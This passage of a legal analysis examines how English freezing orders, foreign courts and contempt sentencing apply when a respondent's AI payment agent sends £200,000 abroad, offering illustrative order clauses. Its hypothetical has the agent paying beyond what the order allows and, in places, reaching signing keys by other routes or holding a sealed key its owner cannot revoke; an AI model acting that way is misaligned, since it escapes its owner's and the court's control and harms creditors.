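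Courts in some other common-law jurisdictions can help quickly. In *Broad Idea v Convoy Collateral* (2021), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from several overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, said that the British Virgin Islands court had the power to freeze assets in support of a claim being heard elsewhere. An applicant could use that power if Ms R's AI agent moved money to a company there.

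The United States is harder, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v Alliance Bond Fund* (1999). Investors held notes from a Mexican toll-road company that was running out of money and using what it had left to pay other creditors. They sued for the debt in a federal court in New York, which ordered the company not to transfer the assets before trial. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the judge had no power to do this. Justice Scalia reasoned that federal courts have the powers that the English Court of Chancery had in 1789, and that the Chancery court would not have frozen a debtor's property for an unsecured creditor who had no judgment. He left it to Congress to create such a remedy. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought these powers should adapt to how easily a modern debtor can move money.

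A federal court will therefore generally refuse to freeze Ms R's New York account before judgment if the applicant's claim is for damages and the account is unconnected to the claim. The rule does not apply in the same way to an applicant who claims to own the money, for example because Ms R stole it. State law may also allow an attachment, in which a court officer secures particular property for a future judgment. Federal courts can use these state remedies, but whether one is available to support an English claim depends on the state.

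*Grupo Mexicano* is much less of an obstacle once the applicant has an English money judgment, because the applicant can ask an American court to recognise the judgment and then enforce it against the account. Recognition may still come too late. Monaco recognised Lakatamia's judgments in July 2017, more than four months after the transfer.

An applicant who cannot freeze the money in America may at least be able to get evidence there. Under section 1782 of Title 28 of the United States Code, a federal court can order a person in its district to produce documents for use in foreign proceedings. The applicant could use it to seek Ms R's instructions and the AI agent's logs from the Californian platform, which may show where the £200,000 went after Panama.

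## What can a court order about AI agents, and how does it punish a breach?

Foreign courts may be too slow to recover money that an AI agent has already sent abroad. The applicant would do better with an English order that requires Ms R to stop the AI agent before it pays anyone. It is unclear whether the model order requires this, but a few extra sentences could remove most of the doubt. If the AI agent sends money anyway and the court finds Ms R in contempt, it may reduce her penalty because the AI agent acted independently.

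### When an applicant can add to the model order

Applicants must explain every departure from the model order. The Ministry of Justice also tells them to include only what is necessary "based on a realistic assessment of what is required". Evidence that Ms R's AI agent pays her suppliers can meet that test. An applicant who knows only that many businesses use such software probably can't meet it, and should wait until Ms R has disclosed her assets.

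*Integral* gives the applicant a good reason to ask for express wording, because without it Ms R could argue that she need not stop software she set up earlier. Asking for it also follows Lord Clarke's advice in *Ablyazov* to change the order to deal with new methods of avoidance.

The three clauses below are illustrations. No court has approved them, and a real order would need adapting to the respondent's software and business.

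### A duty to suspend the AI agent

> **Illustration 1: suspension**
>
> (1) "Automated system" means software that can itself choose whether, when, to whom or in what amount to make a payment or other dealing with the Respondent's assets.
>
> (2) Paragraph 6 applies to dealings that the Respondent makes through an automated system.
>
> (3) Within [12] hours of service of this order, the Respondent must suspend every automated system that the Respondent controls, or withdraw its access to the Respondent's assets, so that it can make no dealing unless the Respondent has first approved that dealing.
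>
> (4) A Respondent who cannot do this must, within the same time, tell the Applicant's legal representatives why, and who can do it.
>
> (5) This paragraph does not permit any dealing that paragraph 6 forbids.

The definition refers to choice because one that covered all software that pays without fresh approval would require Ms R to cancel the standing order for her rent. But the narrower wording leaves unclear whether she must stop a fixed payment that she scheduled before she was served with the order.

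Subparagraph (2) makes clear that she can break the order by using an AI agent, but the applicant must still prove that a particular transfer was hers. A judge should refuse a clause that treats everything the software does as her act, though some applicants would prefer one, because it would make her responsible for what a thief did after hijacking the software.

Subparagraph (3) gives Ms R a deadline, without which a court cannot imprison her for failing to act. A twelve-hour deadline would not have prevented the payment at 1pm on Tuesday, an hour after service, but it would have required her to stop the AI agent well before Friday. The Ministry of Justice warns applicants that unrealistic deadlines for providing information are unacceptable and may lead to costs orders. A judge would probably apply the same standard to a deadline for stopping an AI agent. Twelve hours is ample if Ms R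 can pause the software from her phone, but could be too short for a company that runs dozens of systems. Subparagraph (5) prevents her from treating the twelve hours as permission to let the AI agent empty the account.

The clause is reasonably proportionate because the business can continue. Ms R can still pay a supplier if she approves the payment herself and the order allows it. But the applicant should tell the judge that the clause might interrupt a trade, and offer an exception for closing existing positions.

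A milder clause could let the AI agent keep paying within fixed limits. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system that could support such a clause. It checks each proposed payment against eight rules, including a list of approved addresses, a budget and a minimum balance, and the owner can freeze any AI agent at any time. Wang acknowledges that the protection fails if the AI agent can reach the signing software by another route. Wang's hypothesis, still to be tested, is that the system automatically blocks at least 90 per cent of unauthorised transactions. A minimum balance in one wallet also cannot track Ms R's total assets. Suspending the AI agent is easier for her to understand and for the applicant to check.

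The order could also narrow the exceptions. In a case from 2021 and 2022, a High Court freezing order allowed the respondent £500 a week for living expenses and a reasonable sum for legal costs, but he could not take either from the disputed cryptocurrency. An applicant could ask for a similar limit, so that the exceptions cover only payments Ms R has approved herself.

### Disclosing the AI agent and keeping its records

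> **Illustration 2: disclosure and records**
>
> (1) Within [3] days of service of this order, the Respondent must tell the Applicant's legal representatives the name of each automated system that can spend more than £[amount], the company that provides it, the accounts and wallets it can use, and who can stop it.
>
> (2) The Respondent must not delete or alter the instructions given to an automated system, its settings or its payment records, and must turn off any automatic deletion that the Respondent controls.
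>
> (3) Paragraph 13 applies to this paragraph. The Respondent need not disclose any password or private key.

The clause lists the details because respondents may give vague answers, such as "I use some AI software for payments", that don't help in policing the order. In *SIA Investment Industry v Pardus Wealth Limited and Gregory Robert Bryce* (Bryan, 2024), the respondent's list of assets included "3 horses value £171,000" without naming the horses, and disclosed no bank accounts. The judge found the list so general that it was useless for policing the freezing order.

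The minimum amount in subparagraph (1) follows the Ministry of Justice's advice to set a realistic threshold for disclosing assets. It should apply to the total an AI agent can spend, since one limited to £50 a payment could make thousands of payments. Subparagraph (2) requires Ms R to keep her conversations with the software but not to hand them over. They may include legal advice, medical details or her customers' information, so a judge can decide later what the applicant needs to see. Paragraph 13, on self-incrimination, would still protect her.

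The applicant wants this addition because a list of bank accounts does not show which software can spend from them, and logs that might prove who ordered a transfer may disappear within weeks.

### Naming a host or wallet provider

> **Illustration 3: notice to a provider**
>
> The Applicant will give notice of this order to [company], which operates an automated system for the Respondent under account [number]. Paragraph 17 does not require [company] to suspend any service that cannot be used to deal with the Respondent's assets, or to enquire whether this order permits a payment that the Respondent has individually approved.

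This clause identifies the account, so the technology company's staff cannot reasonably say they did not know which customer the applicant meant. It also gives the company protection similar to what paragraph 19 gives banks. The company could still be in contempt if it knew an approved payment was forbidden and helped to make it. An applicant can justify the change by explaining that a provider with no guidance might close the whole account.

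The clause does not order the company to pause anything. An applicant who wants such an order should normally make the company a respondent and give it a chance to explain what it can do. The Ministry of Justice prefers a separate order for each respondent, which would also make it easier to limit the company's duties to the AI agent it runs.

### What cryptoasset orders since 2023 have achieved

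Cryptocurrency cases are the nearest precedents. No English judge appears to have ordered a respondent to hand over private keys in this period, but in *Joseph Keen Shing Law v Persons Unknown & Huobi Global Limited* the High Court ordered an exchange to convert a customer's coins into money and send it to England. According to CMS's *High Court orders transfer of cryptoassets into England and Wales* (2023), Judge Pelling made the order on 26 January 2023, after the claimant had obtained a worldwide freezing order and default judgments. The exchange had to pay the money to the court's funds office, directly or through the claimant's solicitors.

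The judge treated this as an exceptional order. Mondaq's *English court orders crypto exchange to transfer assets into England and Wales* reports that the exchange neither consented nor objected, and was already helping to keep the fraudsters out of their accounts. Debevoise (2023) lists guidelines for orders to deliver up property. The order must specify clearly what the respondent must transfer, and the recipient should generally be the claimant's solicitor or a receiver appointed by the High Court. Courts should also be slow to make such an order without some evidence that the respondent obtained the property through the alleged wrongdoing.

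Under those guidelines, a clause requiring Ms R to hand over her keys would be hard to justify before judgment, because the applicant doesn't claim that she stole the coins. It would also be a poor safeguard, because she or the AI agent might keep copies of the keys. A judge who wanted to put the coins out of reach could more safely order her to transfer them to a new wallet controlled by a solicitor or receiver.

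An order against a named exchange may achieve nothing if the exchange ignores it. In *Wilden v Person Unknown*, the claimant sought information about the thief from Huobi Global S.A., the owner of the exchange HTX. Reed Smith report that HTX had received the injunction but neither disclosed what the court ordered nor attended the next hearing.

Exchanges also commonly pool their customers' coins. In a Hong Kong case that began in November 2022, Binance agreed to hold an identified customer's account for seven days, but said it could not freeze the wallet the claimant had named because it contained many customers' funds (Reed Smith). Binance's voluntary steps made an application for a freezing order unnecessary, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency*. In another decision, quoted in National Law Review, the court said an injunction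 against an exchange could "serve no useful purpose", because the exchange could not practicably preserve Tether that had long since been mixed with other coins.

These claimants were trying to follow particular stolen coins. Ms R's applicant only needs to stop her spending her balance, so an order naming her customer account should be more workable than one naming a blockchain address. Asking the provider for a temporary hold may also be quicker than waiting for a hearing, although the provider could tell her about the request.

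Some courts have let claimants serve an order by sending a digital token to a wallet. Mourant's *Service of Freezing Injunction on BVI Cryptocurrency Issuers by a Nonfungible Token* (2024) describes a November 2023 British Virgin Islands order that allowed service on an unknown person this way. In Hong Kong, lawyers put an injunction and other documents into eight tokens and sent them to two defendants' wallets, according to The Legal 500's *You have been served (by NFT)*. Howse Williams' *Regulatory Alert* (2025) describes another Hong Kong order that combined a token with a blockchain message and a message through a wallet chat service.

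Han Kun (2026) say that anyone who wants to deal with such a wallet would see the order and could not claim ignorance. That seems too optimistic, because a person or a program can send coins to an address without reading everything stored there. Cointelegraph's *Hong Kong court serves tokenized legal notice to illicit Tron wallets* compares one of these orders to "digital police tape" around 2.65 million stablecoins. Like police tape, the token warns people but doesn't lock anything, so whoever holds the key can still move the coins. A token would add little in Ms R's case because the applicant's lawyers can serve her in person. It might be more useful where an AI agent holds a sealed key, because an exchange that noticed the token could refuse the coins.

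### How English judges choose a penalty

Mr Justice Mellor (2026), in *DBLP Sea Cow Limited v Lars Steffensen*, set out the current approach, which comes largely from the Supreme Court's decision in *Crosland*. A judge works through these steps:

1. Assess how serious the contempt is, from the respondent's culpability and the harm caused, intended or likely.
2. Consider whether a fine would be enough.
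3. If only prison will do, choose the shortest term that reflects the seriousness.
4. Allow for mitigation, such as genuine remorse, and for the effect on others, such as the respondent's children.
5. Reduce the term for an early admission.
6. Decide whether to suspend it.

The High Court's judgment in *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Dr Craig Steven Wright* explains that there are no formal sentencing guidelines for contempt, and that judges should bear in mind that it is desirable to keep first-time offenders out of prison. But that principle seldom helps people who deliberately break freezing orders much. The judgment quotes Court of Appeal guidance that a deliberate and substantial breach normally leads to immediate imprisonment, for months rather than weeks and possibly for more than a year. The maximum sentence is two years, and the prisoner is automatically released after serving half.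 Because the maximum is short, judges do not reserve it for the worst case imaginable.

Lars Steffensen received the full two years in July 2026. He had sold 2.5 million shares that he held on trust for the claimant, then refused to reveal where the proceeds had gone, despite four court orders. The claimant had recovered £119 on a judgment for $7.125 million. Intention matters when the court sets the penalty, and Mellor was sure that Mr Steffensen had intended every breach.

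### Fifteen months for Gregory Bryce

Gregory Bryce, the owner of the unnamed horses, had agreed to buy €3 million of nickel wire but had not paid. A judge froze his assets in November 2023. Besides giving the inadequate list, Mr Bryce failed to swear the required affidavit on time. In December he also extended a loan secured on his house, which added £110,194.96 in fees to the debt. He had applied for the extension earlier and wanted to avoid losing the house. Bryan held that neither fact excused him, because he should have asked the applicant to agree or gone back to court.

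Mr Bryce had also failed to mention a property in Tenerife that he had bought for €500,000 the previous year. He said he had forgotten about it. He admitted the breaches only during the contempt hearing, through his barrister. He swore an affidavit over the lunch break, but it was still incomplete.

In the sentencing judgment in *SIA Investment Industry v Pardus Wealth and Gregory Bryce* (Bryan, 2025), the judge placed the contempt in the most serious category. Mr Bryce had deliberately withheld the information the applicant needed to find his assets, and was still withholding it. The judge reduced the sentence somewhat for his depression, his late admissions and prison conditions, but refused to suspend it because Mr Bryce had done nothing to comply in the three months since the finding of contempt and did not promise to do so.

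The court sentenced Mr Bryce to 15 months. If he complied promptly and fully, he could ask the court to reduce the sentence, but to no less than six months. The six months punished what he had already done, and the other nine gave him a reason to disclose his assets.

### What an admission is worth

Bryan notes that judges are guided by the discounts for guilty pleas in criminal cases. An admission at the first stage reduces the sentence by a third. After that, the maximum reduction is a quarter, which falls to a tenth on the first day of trial and may fall to nothing later.

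An admission does not necessarily keep a respondent out of prison. In *Ahmad v Ouajjou and Perez* (2024), Moulder sentenced a couple who had admitted breaking worldwide freezing orders. Each received nine months, although they had young children (4 Pump Court, *Stephen Cogley KC and Simon Goldstone are successful in contempt application*). They had not attended court for cross-examination, and 4 Pump Court warns that judges may give little or no weight to mitigation that cannot be tested that way. In *Lim v Ong (Sentencing)* (2024), Bacon sentenced a respondent to 22 months even though he had stopped contesting the allegations before the hearing (Charles Russell Speechlys).

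Most of these sentences were largely for hiding information, whereas the complaint against Ms R is that money left her account. A spending case may therefore be a closer comparison. *FCA Probe Target Gets 12 Months In Jail For Contempt* (Beaver, 2025) reports a 12-month sentence for a businessman who deliberately spent $84,000 on luxury items, travel and hotels despite restrictions on his assets. Ms R's transfer is larger, but she may not have chosen to make it. St John's Buildings' *12 month prison sentence for failing to provide asset information* describes a respondent who received the same term after a "deliberate policy of non-engagement" with a freezing order.

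### How the AI agent's independence could reduce the penalty

No English judge appears to have sentenced anyone for a transfer by an AI agent, so applying these principles to Ms R requires inference. Suppose the judge finds her in contempt over the £200,000 because she foresaw that the AI agent might overspend and did too little to prevent it. The harm to the applicant is the same as if she had made the payment herself, but she is less culpable because she did not choose it.

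That could decide whether the penalty is prison or a fine. Bryan cites a textbook's view, based on a Court of Appeal decision, that committal to prison will almost certainly require a "knowing and deliberate" breach. If Ms R had told the AI agent to stay within the order, a fine, or no penalty beyond paying the applicant's costs, would seem more appropriate. Those costs can be substantial. Mr Bryce had to pay almost £100,000.

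Judges also consider whether other people's conduct put the respondent in breach. This factor does not exactly fit the AI agent, which is not a person, so Ms R would do better to argue that the breach was unintentional. The factor would fit better if the platform had removed her spending limit during an update without telling her.

The agent's independence should do little to reduce Ms R's punishment if she created it to avoid blame. In Bryan, Mr Bryce said he had relied on drink and drugs at the time of his breaches. The court gave this no real weight as mitigation, because he would have known that they could make his depression worse. Similarly, if Ms R switched off the approval step after reading the order, she could hardly ask for leniency on the ground that nobody had approved the payment. A judge who was sure that she did it to distance herself from the transfer might treat it as making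 the contempt worse.

The judge may remain unsure whether Ms R secretly ordered the payment. When Bryan sentenced Mr Bryce, he disregarded suspicious evidence about two companies because he could not be sure it showed further untruths. On the same approach, Ms R should not receive a longer sentence for an instruction the applicant has not proved. But if she wants credit for the precautions she says she took, she should be ready to give evidence about them in person.

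### What Ms R can do after the transfer

The table assumes that Ms R is in contempt and has no good defence left. It separates existing guidance from inference about AI agents.

| Her response | Likely effect on the penalty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the whole £200,000 to England | A fine may be enough | Court of Appeal guidance on contempts that respondents have put right |
| Admits the contempt at the first opportunity | About a third off any prison term | Guidance on guilty pleas |
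| Switches off the AI agent and proves it | Some reduction, because another breach is less likely | Inference from the weight judges give to co-operation |
| Discloses the complete logs | Some reduction, and more if they help to trace the money | Inference from the disclosure cases |
| Switches off the AI agent but leaves the money abroad | Little reduction | Inference, because most of the harm remains |

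Speed matters because the recipient may spend the money or send it on. If Ms R notices the transfer within an hour, her bank might be able to recall it. If the AI agent paid in cryptoassets, she would have to persuade the recipient to send them back. If she could not get the money back, she could replace it by bringing £200,000 to England from her foreign savings, which the domestic order does not freeze. A judge would probably give her considerable credit for that, because the applicant would again have £1,150,000 to enforce against.

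Disclosing the logs could also prove the case against her. She has a right to silence, and if she has an arguable defence, she should take legal advice before giving up that right. If she has no arguable defence, she can admit the contempt while maintaining that she never intended the payment. The judge would then have to decide how culpable she was, and the logs might be her best evidence.

If the AI agent is still running when the judge sentences Ms R, part of the sentence could encourage her to stop it. Mellor mentions two cases in which the court suspended a prison sentence for a month to give the respondent time to comply. A judge could suspend Ms R's sentence on condition that she withdraws the AI agent's access by a set date. This would be pointless if the agent's key were sealed and she had no way to stop it. Any sentence would then have to be justified as punishment for what she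 had already done.
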